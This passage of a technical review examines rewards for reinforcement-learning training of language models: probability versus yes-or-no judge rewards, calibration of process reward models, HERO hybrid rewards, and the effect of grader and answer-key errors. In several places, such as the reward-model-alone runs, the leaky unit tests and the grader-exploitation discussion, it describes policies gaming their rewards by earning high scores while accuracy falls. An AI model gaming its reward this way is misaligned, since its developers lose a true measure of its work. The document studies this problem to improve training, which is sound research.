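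Sampling verdicts from the hesitant judge would be worse than using its probabilities. Both rewards have the same average before they are divided by the standard deviation, but random verdicts increase the standard deviation, so the division halves the useful gap. In this example, the policy would also need about four times as many answers to get an equally precise update, compared with only about 4% more for the confident judge. If Su and colleagues sampled verdicts at full temperature, their equal results on mathematics are some evidence that the judge was nearly certain, since a hesitant one should have slowed the binary runs. If they thresholded the judge's probabilities instead, the results are much weaker evidence of its certainty.

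The yes-or-no reward seems more likely to have come from thresholding than from sampling. The model card for the smaller judge, *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-RLVR*, lists two kinds of reward, "greedy" and "prob", and its example code turns sampling off. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely word. The released reward software also sets the temperature to 0, and gives a reward of 1 if YES is more likely than NO and 0 otherwise. For the probability reward, it divides P(YES) by P(YES) + P(NO), a rescaling that is missing from the paper's formula. The original runs may have used different code. Su and colleagues must have allowed some variation between votes in their separate test of majority voting, because the judge's agreement with GPT-4o on elementary-school questions changed slightly, from a kappa of 0.844 with one vote to 0.838 with ten.

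### When the judge hesitates on some problems only

Thresholded verdicts and probabilities differ in their effect if the judge is surer about some problems than about others. Suppose it gives right answers 0.99 and wrong answers 0.01 on clear problems, but 0.6 and 0.4 on ambiguous ones. With thresholding, the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers is 1 on both kinds of problem. With probabilities, the gap is 0.98 on the clear problems and 0.2 on the ambiguous ones, so the ambiguous problems have about a fifth as much influence on the policy. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch preserves this ratio, but GRPO would remove the difference because it scales each problem separately.

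The explanation that Su and colleagues give for exam questions probably applies best here. Whether the lower weight helps depends on the judge's calibration. If its low-confidence verdicts are often wrong, the policy loses little by learning less from them and avoids some bad updates. If they are nearly always right, the probability reward wastes good information.

The high-school mathematics questions have the longest reference answers, so their matches may be the most ambiguous. Averaged over the six pairs, probability rewards gained 0.5 points on these questions but lost 0.5 on elementary-school questions and 0.6 on middle-school ones. This pattern fits the explanation, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

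It is harder to explain why probabilities did not help with REINFORCE++, since the exam questions and judges were the same and the judges should have been just as hesitant. Across the three algorithms, the binary runs varied more, ending between 26.6% (REINFORCE) and 30.3% (REINFORCE++), while the probability runs ended between 28.8% and 31.2%. A smoother reward may help mainly when the algorithm is noisy, as REINFORCE is because it doesn't compare answers to the same problem. This is at most part of the explanation, because RLOO does make that comparison and still benefited from probabilities.

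### How small a difference the runs could reveal

From chance in the test alone, the difference between two scores near 62% on 9,000 test questions has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. For two scores near 29% on 6,000 exam questions, the margin is about 1.6 points. Both margins are probably somewhat too high, because they treat the two policies' results as independent even though both policies answered the same questions.

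Scores also vary with training, because another run with different random choices would produce a different policy. Su and colleagues report no repeated runs, but runs with the two judges can serve as rough repeats, since the smaller judge learned from the larger. Changing the judge while keeping the algorithm and the type of reward moved the mathematics score by up to 1.4 points and the exam score by up to 1.2. Binary and probability rewards never differed by more than 0.8 points on mathematics, so a real effect of about a point in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

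By the same comparison, the gains of nearly 4 points with REINFORCE on exam questions look real, at least for this set of training problems. The smaller gains with RLOO are less certain. In a separate experiment on the effect of more data, Su and colleagues trained with RLOO and binary rewards from the 7B judge on a different sample of problems. The policy scored 30.8% on exam questions after 20,000 problems and 32.4% after 40,000. In the main experiment, the same combination reached only 28.1% after 30,000 problems. That difference is larger than the 1.9 points gained by switching to probabilities. After 100,000 problems, the policy trained with binary rewards reached 35.0%, higher than any result in the main comparison. Su and colleagues did not repeat this longer experiment with probability rewards.

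Other recent experiments have similar limits. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared two runs that differed only in the judge supplying the probabilities, and found a difference of 1.3 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +3.1) on 500 mathematics problems with four answers each. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO and found a difference of −0.2 points (interval −2.3 to +1.8). It also applied a statistical test for equivalence. Su's team report no such test, and without one, similar scores are only weak evidence of equivalence.

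A still simpler explanation for the mathematics results is that the type of reward made little difference once the judge was good enough. All twelve policies in the table scored between 61.2% and 63.0%, regardless of algorithm, judge or type of reward, while training with the untrained 7B judge led to 58.8%. With a good enough judge, the policy may have learned all it could from the 30,000 problems, whichever reward it received. Learning curves could show whether it learned faster with one type of reward.

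The test is also limited because its grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had supplied the rewards for half of the policies and the training data for the judge that rewarded the other half. If a policy learned to write wrong answers that this model accepts, the test would count them as right. Probabilities could plausibly encourage this more than verdicts do, because they reward a policy for raising P(YES) from 0.90 to 0.99, even though the verdict is YES either way. They could also encourage it less, if the judge gives a lower P(YES) to the wrong answers it accepts than to right ones. Comparing the two kinds of reward on this point would require an independent grader.

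A better experiment would train on sampled verdicts, thresholded verdicts and probabilities from the same judge, repeat each run several times, and record the judge's probabilities throughout training. Measuring the share of those probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 would directly test the guess about near-certainty.

### A graded reward that failed

Su and colleagues also compared a binary and a graded reward that needed no judge. The binary one checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response. The graded one, called Jaccard similarity, measured how many words the two texts shared:

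> similarity = words in both texts / words in either text

It did much worse than the binary check with every algorithm:

| Algorithm | Mathematics, binary check | Mathematics, word overlap | Exam questions, binary check | Exam questions, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 57.2 | 41.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |
| REINFORCE++ | 56.5 | 46.2 | 25.0 | 21.4 |
| RLOO | 58.5 | 44.6 | 26.3 | 16.6 |

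With REINFORCE, the policy trained on word overlap ended below the 43.4% it had scored on mathematics before training.

Suppose the reference answer to the earlier train problem is "3 hours". The response "Divide 210 by 70 to get 3 hours" and the reference contain eight different words between them and share two, so the response earns 2/8 = 0.25. The wrong answer "4 hours" earns 0.33 because it shares one word out of three, and the right answer "180 minutes" earns 0. A policy trained on these scores learns to leave out its working and imitate the wording of reference answers. Su and colleagues also suspect that extra words lowered the scores of right answers. They suggest comparing sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a sentence means. That could help with "180 minutes", but the wrong answer "4 hours" is also close in meaning to "3 hours".

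The failure of word overlap as a reward is not evidence against probability rewards, although both lie between 0 and 1 and Su's team call both "soft". A word-overlap score of 0.33 for "4 hours" doesn't mean that the answer has a 33% chance of being right. Recalibration wouldn't fix the ranking of the answers either, because a curve that rises with the score would still place "4 hours" above the correct response with its working.

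*What Broke & Why* gives a more recent example of the same danger. The guide recommends graded rewards for hard problems because they can distinguish between wrong attempts, but in one of its runs such a reward stayed at 0.50 while accuracy fell.

Graded rewards can also work well without being probabilities. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) compared two rewards for code: a "hard" reward given only for passing every test, and a "soft" reward equal to the share of tests passed. On LiveCodeBench V5, a set of programming problems, the policy trained with the soft reward scored 61.0, compared with 59.2 for the hard reward. A program that passes nine out of ten tests earns a soft reward of 0.9, even though it is certainly wrong. The 1.8-point gain is therefore evidence about partial credit and has no bearing on how sure a judge should be.

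## Scores for unfinished and partly right solutions

The share of tests that a program passes measures how much of the work is right, and that is only one of three things a graded score can mean. A score can also be the probability that a finished answer is right, which is what a judge's confidence has meant so far. For a solution that the policy is still writing, it can be the probability that the policy will finish it correctly. The train problem shows how far apart these can be (the probabilities for the unfinished solution are invented):

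| What the policy has written | Chance that the answer is right | Chance of finishing correctly | Quality of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Divide 210 by 70", with no answer yet | no answer to judge | 0.99 for a strong policy, 0.70 for one that is bad at division | good |
| Divides 210 by 70, ends with "4 hours" | 0 | 0 | partly good |
| Counts the digits in 210, ends with "3 hours" | 1 | 1 | poor |

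Only the two probabilities can be calibrated, because a mark for quality doesn't predict an outcome.

### What the score of a step stands for

Developers of process reward models disagree about what a step's score should mean. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that the step itself is correct. It marks each solution only up to the first wrong step, because it is unclear what counts as a correct step after that. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead defines the score as the probability that the final answer will be right, given the problem and the steps so far.

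A step can be correct without helping. Writing "210 is an even number" is correct but leaves the chance of solving the train problem where it was. A useful step can also look pointless, and *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that a model may need trivial or repetitive steps on its way to a right answer. It therefore rewards the change in the chance of success:

> progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

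If a step raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.7, it earns 0.1. Rewarding the full 0.7 would mostly credit the step for the good position it started from. *AgentPRM* (2025), which deals with models that carry out tasks over many actions, uses both the chance of success, which it calls promise, and the change in that chance, which it calls progress.

The chance of success always belongs to a particular policy π:

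> Q^π(steps so far) = P(π reaches a right answer when it continues from these steps)

A process reward model receives the problem and the steps so far, but not the identity of the policy that will write the rest. If a weak policy would finish correctly from some step 70% of the time and a strong one 99% of the time, no single score for that step can be calibrated for both. The model might infer the policy from its writing style, but only after the policy has written something.

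### Overestimated chances of success

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) measured how far process reward models misjudge the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. Six policies solved problems step by step from MATH-500 and the much harder AIME, a competition for American school students. After each step, the same policy continued the solution eight times, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer served as the true chance of success. The main process reward model was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong open model for its size.

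| Policy | MATH-500: solved | Brier before | Brier after | AIME: solved | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.4% | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.205 | 0.121 | 2.7% | 0.227 | 0.041 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.154 | 0.127 | 9.3% | 0.330 | 0.073 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.101 | 0.082 | 8.9% | 0.289 | 0.072 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.161 | 0.089 | 7.8% | 0.385 | 0.078 |
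| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.148 | 0.083 | 14.1% | 0.414 | 0.069 |

"Before" and "after" refer to a correction that Park and colleagues applied. These Brier scores compare the model's score with the share of eight continuations that succeeded, rather than with a single outcome of 0 or 1. A perfect model would therefore have a Brier score close to 0, even on solutions with a 50% chance of success.

Most of the error before the correction came from scores that were too high. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the Brier score would fall only from 0.414 to 0.402 if scores that were too low counted as perfect. Park and colleagues conclude that the overestimate is worse on harder problems and for weaker policies. The error was larger on harder problems for five of the six policies. Weaker policies also had larger errors on MATH-500, where the two Llama models had the largest. But on AIME the weakest policy had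 the smallest error, and the two R1 models, which learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, had the largest. Perhaps a one-billion-parameter model's attempts at an AIME problem look obviously wrong, while a reasoning model's attempts look convincing but usually fail. The weaker policies do have larger errors on AIME under a measure that gives every score bin equal weight, however few solutions it contains.

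The correction uses quantile regression. Instead of one best guess, the process reward model learns to output several values, such as one that the true chance of success should fall below only 10% of the time. For a prediction r, a measured share p and a quantile β, the loss is

> β · max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p)

At β = 0.1, an overestimate is penalized nine times as heavily as an equally large underestimate, which keeps the prediction cautiously low. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a small part of the model to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, using 500 problems from the MATH training set. The table gives the results for the 50% quantile. The most dramatic figure is 0.003 for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, but a constant prediction of 0 would do about as well there because that policy almost never succeeds.

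Standard methods that apply one curve to every score, such as temperature scaling, worked less well, especially on AIME. One curve is enough when all the scores are too high in the same way, which was roughly true for the weakest policy. Fine-tuning can also account for the kind of question and how far along the solution is.

Park and colleagues used the corrected scores to decide how many answers to sample for each question. To have a probability C of getting at least one right answer when each attempt succeeds with probability p, the policy needs

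> n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. With C = 0.99, that is 2 attempts if p is 0.9, but 44 if p is 0.1. If the model gives 0.9 when the true chance is 0.1, the two attempts will include a right answer only 19% of the time.

The uncorrected scores led to an average of 1.04 attempts per MATH-500 question for all six policies, because the model saw only the question at that stage. A question gets a single attempt only if its score is at least 0.99, so at least 96% of the questions must have scored that high. The policies' actual success rates ranged from 23% to 80%. With corrected scores, Llama-3.2-1B made about 41 attempts per question and its accuracy rose from 23% to 46%. It reached 48% when it always made 64 attempts.

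### A second correction, and what neither study tested

Quantile regression estimates each quantile separately, so its 10% quantile can be higher than its 50% quantile, which is impossible in a real distribution. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) replaced it with a method based on optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another by moving probability as little as possible. When the distributions are over single numbers, this means keeping the numbers in order, which gives a rising curve from which a developer can read any quantile. They fitted such curves to the activations of a process reward model as well as its scores.

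With the same Qwen process reward model, their method lowered the Brier score by an average of 44% on MATH-500 and 66% on AIME, compared with 25% and 47% for a simple version of quantile regression. The MATH-500 figures include problems from the fitting data, so AIME is the better test. Results were mixed for ReasonEval, another process reward model. Its average error fell, but the error on Qwen-2.5-7B's solutions rose on both test sets. For Math-Shepherd, an older model, the correction raised the Brier score on AIME by an average of 52%, making it worse.

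Ma and colleagues explain that their method keeps the ranking quality of the model it corrects, so it helps only where that ranking is already reliable. They don't report a measure of ranking, though, and their figures allow another explanation. On AIME solutions by R1-Qwen-7B, Math-Shepherd started with a Brier score of 0.17 and Qwen's model with 0.72. Math-Shepherd's scores therefore needed less correction, and an adjustment learned from easier problems could more easily make them worse.

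Both teams used corrected scores to set the number of attempts, then picked among the complete answers with the original scores. Neither trained a policy on corrected scores. Park and colleagues note that picking the best answer requires only that the scores rank the answers correctly. Overestimates would also do no harm in GRPO if they were the same for every solution to a problem. They would do harm if they were larger for convincing failures, and there are hints of this in the AIME results. A correction fitted before training would also go out of date, because the policy becomes more likely to finish correctly from the same step as it learns. *Rewarding Progress* measures the chance of success under a separate "prover" policy, which would avoid this problem if the prover stayed fixed.

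### When every answer is wrong

Graded scores can help most when an answer check rejects every answer in a group, since all the advantages are then zero. Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), cited earlier by its subtitle, *What Broke & Why*, describes an extreme case. A 32-billion-parameter model was learning competition mathematics from a binary reward, with eight attempts per problem. In about 70% of its training steps, every attempt failed and the model learned nothing. Verma nearly stopped the run before noticing that the average reward in the remaining steps was a healthy 0.48.

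A better estimate of whether each answer is right would not help in steps where all the answers are wrong, because an ideal judge would give every answer 0. A less capable judge would give them different probabilities, as can happen in Agnihotri and Kapoor's hard-problem runs, but the differences would reflect the judge's uncertainty rather than the merit of the answers. A useful score for an all-wrong group has to measure how close each answer is to being right.

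Suppose one wrong answer to the train problem divides 210 by 70 but makes a slip, while another multiplies the two numbers. Encouraging the first makes a later group more likely to contain a right answer, which the check can then reward. But GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage, so the update encourages the slip along with the division. And if the wrong answer with the neater layout gets a higher score, dividing by the group's spread produces a full-sized update even when the difference in scores is small.

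### Partial credit within limits set by a check

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tried to get the benefit of partial credit without letting it overrule the answer check. Their method, HERO, first splits a group into the answers that the check accepts and those it rejects. It then rescales the scores of a reward model separately within each part:

> accepted: 1 − β + 2β · (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)
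>
> rejected: −α + 2α · (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

Here s is the reward model's score for an answer, and s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores in the same part of the group. With α = β = 0.05, rejected answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so every accepted answer gets a higher reward than any rejected one. Within each part, only a score's position between s_min and s_max matters, so the reward model does not need to be calibrated.

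The limits also restrict how far HERO can correct the check's mistakes. In the earlier example, a strict check rejects "180 minutes" and accepts three other answers, so "180 minutes" can score at most 0.05. Without division by the group's spread, its advantage would rise only from −0.375 to about −0.33, and training would still discourage it. HERO can encourage a wrongly rejected answer only if the check rejects most or all of the group.

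Tao and colleagues justify keeping the check in charge with a test on 750 answers to 250 problems whose answers are hard to verify. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, outputs a score with no fixed scale, so they tried several cut-offs for counting an answer as right:

| Grader | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | Right among those accepted | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
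| Reward model, cut-off 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 67.7% | 0.45 |
| Reward model, cut-off 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 72.7% | 0.51 |
| Reward model, cut-off 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 76.6% | 0.50 |
| Reward model, cut-off 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 78.5% | 0.44 |
| Best rule-based check | 68.4% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.68 |

With a low cut-off, the reward model accepts nearly all the right answers but also almost half of the wrong ones. At a cut-off of 7, it accepts fewer right answers than the check does but still accepts 18.1% of the wrong ones.

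Tao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems at a time, with rewards from the reward model, the check or HERO. They also tried Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a yes-or-no judge. GPT-4o graded the trained models on two tests with hard-to-verify answers, and the table gives the average percentage right. The average before reinforcement learning was 47.1%.

| Training problems | Reward model alone | Check alone | 7B judge | HERO |
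|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 54.6 | 57.1 | 62.5 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | 54.0 | 58.9 | 63.3 | 64.1 |

HERO's 9.2-point lead over the check in the first row is probably real, since chance in the tests alone gives it a margin of error of about 5 points. But the lead shrinks to 2.3 points when the training problems are hard to verify, which is odd because a reward model should help most there. This may be because Tao and colleagues generated solutions and labelled a problem hard to verify if the check rejected the answer, so the set probably includes many problems that were too hard to solve. The 7B judge also did nearly as well as HERO on the mixed problems, so much of the benefit may come from better grading and not from partial credit.

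Other comparisons support HERO's design. Giving graded rewards to rejected answers while keeping a flat reward for accepted ones raised the score on one hard-to-verify test from 62.2 to 68.4, which fits the idea that partial credit matters most among failures. Adding the reward model's score to the check's verdict without separate limits scored 60.2 to 61.4, depending on the weights, compared with 73.2 for HERO. In such a sum, a wrong answer with a high enough score can get a higher reward than a right one.

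The reward model was unsafe to use on its own. When it supplied the whole reward on hard-to-verify problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 40 in 150 training steps, while the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero at step 150. The table's figures for the reward model alone presumably come from earlier in training.

Tao and colleagues also measured how well the reward model ranked accepted answers above rejected ones in groups that contained both, taking the check's verdicts as the truth. The average AUROC was 0.79 and the median 0.92, though in 14% of groups the ranking was close to chance. The model can therefore usually distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but HERO uses the check for that. It uses the model to rank wrong answers against each other, and Tao and colleagues did not directly measure how well the model does this.

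HERO multiplies all the rewards in a group by a weight that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more, but GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would cancel this weight. Tao and colleagues still report that the weight raised one test score from 69.4 to 73.2. They may have left out the division or applied the weight to the advantages afterwards, but a difference of 3.8 points on 250 questions could also be chance.

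### Expected ratings

A judge that rates answers on a scale can also give partial credit, but whole-number ratings produce many ties. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, avoid them by using the probabilities of all the possible ratings instead of only the most likely one:

> expected rating = Σ (probability of rating v) · v

If a judge gives one answer a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, the expected rating is 4.4. If the probabilities for another answer are 0.9 and 0.1, its expected rating is 4.1. The most likely rating is 4 for both answers. Kwok and colleagues use a 20-point scale and average the result over several criteria and repeated evaluations.

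On pairs of attempts at computer tasks from Terminal-Bench, an ordinary judge produced ties 26.7% of the time, and expected ratings produced none. But breaking a tie doesn't guarantee the right order. For one pair that Kwok and colleagues examined, a judge with a 5-point scale preferred the right attempt in 12 of 100 evaluations and tied in the other 88. Expected ratings on the same scale ranked the right attempt higher 69 times and lower 31 times. On a 20-point scale, the split was 77 to 23. Settling the 88 ties by coin toss would have given about 56 to 44, so the judge's probabilities contained useful information.

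An expected rating mixes two of the meanings of a graded score, how correct the answer is and how certain the judge is. Kwok and colleagues tell the judge that 1 means incorrect, 10 borderline and 20 correct. An expected rating of 10.5 could therefore come from a judge that puts nearly all its probability on ratings close to 10, or from one that splits it evenly between 1 and 20. Kwok and colleagues also describe finer scales as better calibrated, but their evidence is that these scales separate the scores of right and wrong attempts more clearly, which is closer to ranking ability than to calibration.

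They also used these ratings in training. On MATH, Qwen3-8B wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared them in pairs. They standardized each solution's result within its group, multiplied it by 0.1, and added it to the rewards for a correct answer and proper format. Two standardized scores in a group of 16 can differ by at most about 5.7, so the comparisons could change the difference between two solutions' rewards by at most 0.57. If a right answer earns 1, it still gets a higher total reward than any wrong answer with the same format reward, much as in HERO.

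Kwok and colleagues introduced the extra reward because all the solutions in a group are often wrong early in training. With it, the policy reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer steps, averaged over three runs. That figure does not include the compute used for the comparisons.

The gain was larger on a robot task involving a bottle of ketchup, where training was about 1.8 times as efficient and the final success rate was 76% instead of 69%, averaged over five runs. A vision-language model rated the robot's progress in ten frames of each attempt, and each rating was added to the reward for that moment. By default, only successful attempts received this extra reward, so the experiment is evidence that graded scores can show which parts of a success were useful, but it provides little evidence about learning from failures.

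### Is a graded reward better than a binary one?

Verma advises practitioners to make rewards continuous wherever possible, but accepts a binary reward where the task is truly pass or fail and the policy already succeeds sometimes. The run mentioned earlier shows the risk of a graded reward. It trained a search agent on F1, another measure of word overlap, and the reward stayed at 0.50 while exact matches fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

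Verma therefore adds the condition that the graded quantity should be as close as possible to the goal. When a model has to locate an object in a picture, the overlap between its box and the correct one is nearly the goal, so it is hard to exploit. Grading by closeness to the right number is riskier in mathematics, since bad reasoning can produce a number near the answer. On the train problem, "4 hours" is closer to 3 than "140 hours" is, but that alone does not show better reasoning.

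Another safeguard is to pay extra rewards only when the main goal has been met:

> reward = goal + g(goal) · extras

The gate g is close to 0 for a failed attempt and larger for a successful one. This kept Verma's search agent from earning rewards for good search habits when its answers were wrong. But if every attempt in a group fails, a strict gate removes all the extra rewards, and the policy again learns nothing from that group. HERO instead scores failures within a narrow range, so it depends on its reward model to rank them sensibly.

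Verma's compromise for agents that fill in web forms is to reward partial progress, but only if a program confirms it, for example by checking that the fields contain the correct values. Few mathematics problems come with a program that can check the intermediate steps, so a model usually has to assign partial credit. The policy then learns from that model's mistakes as well.

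## What judge errors do to training

The error rates quoted earlier for a rule check and a language-model judge on MATH-500, which Gupta and Joshi use, come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025). The rule check erred only by rejecting right answers, while the judge also accepted about a third of the wrong ones.

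The judge's false positives matter most on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem half the time, 29% of the answers the judge accepts are wrong. If the policy solves it only 10% of the time, 78% of the accepted answers are wrong.

Other graders have quite different error rates. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two Qwen3 models found errors in their own answers to olympiad problems. When the models reported an error, they were right at least 95% of the time, but they caught only 9% to 13% of wrong answers, and 44% to 46% of the answers they accepted were wrong. El Mansouri and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi cite, found the opposite tendency in the reward model AceMath-7B-RM. The table gives these rates, with the Qwen3 models' false negative rates calculated from the other figures.

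| Grader | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, deliberately corrupted answers | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| Language-model judge, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, its own olympiad answers | 0.5% | 87.5% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B, its own olympiad answers | 0.2% | 91.2% | 0.09 |

AceMath-7B-RM accepted far more wrong answers in the test by Tao and colleagues described earlier. The 2.0% was measured on wrong answers that researchers made by altering right ones, and those may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes. Error rates also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Zhou and colleagues in which a reference-free judge caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

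The effect of a judge error on training depends on whether the policy can influence the error. Gupta and Joshi follow *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) in calling an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on some other feature of the problem or the answer. They call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce that feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

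### Random errors

In the Python runs mentioned earlier, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 problems. They graded each program with unit tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They trained for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty and averaged five runs for each setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Solved after training |
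|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The policy improved whenever J was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and collapsed when it was slightly negative, as the theory predicts. The two settings with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, or about eight problems, and their order fits the formula J / σ from earlier. If the policy solved every problem 12.8% of the time, learning would start at 52% of full speed with the grader that rejects right answers and at 23% with the one that accepts wrong answers. The policy actually achieved 40% and 23%, respectively, of the gain it made without errors. The formula predicts the reverse order on problems that the policy usually solves, so this experiment does not show that false positives are always the more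 harmful kind of random error.

Rad and colleagues' results also don't settle whether random errors affect only the speed of learning, because the policies were still improving when training stopped. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computing power closes the gap, using small Qwen2.5 models on school word problems. The gap persisted even when the models sampled many more answers per problem. This doesn't directly test the theory's prediction that the gap closes with longer training, because extra samples mainly make each update more precise.

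A KL penalty changes the prediction. Rad and colleagues show that, with the penalty, the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances that of the starting policy. Random errors weaken the pull of the reward, so they lower the final accuracy however long training lasts. Gupta and Joshi use this to explain why the models El Mansouri and colleagues trained with a KL penalty for a fixed time lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points to random flips.

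How the errors are spread also matters. When Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye flipped every reward in up to 15% of groups, the result stayed within 2 points of the error-free one. Flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that when every answer in a group is wrong, flipping all the rewards still leaves them equal, so the group produces no update. If each reward in such a group of eight instead has a 10% chance of flipping, there is a 57% chance that at least one will, and GRPO then produces a full-sized update based only on noise.

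Models also differ in how many reward errors they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though J is 0.4 at that error rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

When a grader's error rates are known and its errors are random, a simple correction removes the bias:

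> corrected reward = (verdict − false positive rate) / J

The corrected reward averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. This correction only shifts and stretches the rewards, so GRPO would cancel it. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their correction after GRPO divides by the group's spread. They also developed a version that needs only the false negative rate, which a small language model can estimate during training by rechecking some rejected answers.

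### Wrong answer keys

Even a faultless comparison gives the wrong reward if the reference answer is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied reference answers that repeat the policy's mistakes. They started from a dataset in which every reference answer was supposedly a wrong answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Other researchers had trained on it with little apparent harm. After checking it with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and a language-model judge, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data, mostly because the supposedly wrong answers were right. That left 12,769 problems with wrong reference answers.

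Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on these keys than when trained on correct ones, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of harder competition problems. It did no better than when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The average drop in score across the tests grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

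The policy's average reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the correct ones, because it was already likely to write the answers in the wrong keys. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which training rewards the policy for mistakes it already tends to make and so makes it less likely to produce anything else. With several attempts per problem, the policy's solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower after training than before.

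The sign of J does not predict these results. When every key is wrong, the grader rejects right answers and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative. Yet the policy's accuracy on a single attempt did not fall below its starting level on average, perhaps because the policy still learned to present its answers properly. Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers as keys. Almost no answer matches such a key, so J is close to zero, but accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting level.

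*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer key does harm only if the policy can produce that answer. Otherwise the group produces no update. Random keys should then be nearly harmless, so the collapse is surprising. It may have happened because a few answers matched the keys by luck. In Zhu and Kang's groups of sixteen, a single accepted answer gets an advantage of +3.87, so training may have strongly reinforced guessing.

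*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that training tolerates more errors. With some reference answers replaced by the model's most frequent wrong answer, results in most settings stayed close to those from correct answers until more than 30% were wrong. The disagreement with Zhu and Kang may be small, since they measured a loss of only 1.5 points with 10% wrong. But they found no safe error rate, and Cai and colleagues' correction did not recover the loss even with the true error rates.

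Human errors can harm training just as much. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples for translating questions into database queries and corrected 62% of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

Weak unit tests also make systematic errors, since a wrong program that passes them once will pass every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the harm on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, or about 105 each in an extended version. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 tasks with either the original or the extended tests, in five runs of 400 steps each.

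The training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but accuracy on held-out tasks was only 0.20 points lower, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on that loss. Both policies had gained only about 2 points from training, so even a loss within that limit could be a third of the gain. The experiment shows that the damage was small in short runs with a small model, where training had added little accuracy that could be lost.

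False positives were as common at the start of training as at the end. Zhang found that the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. On the task that produced the most lasting false positives, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different, so the policy had not converged on one trick. The true error rate was also lower than it seemed. Zhang confirmed that about half of the 2,821 accepted programs that failed the extra tests were wrong, but many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty.

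### Why these results are compatible

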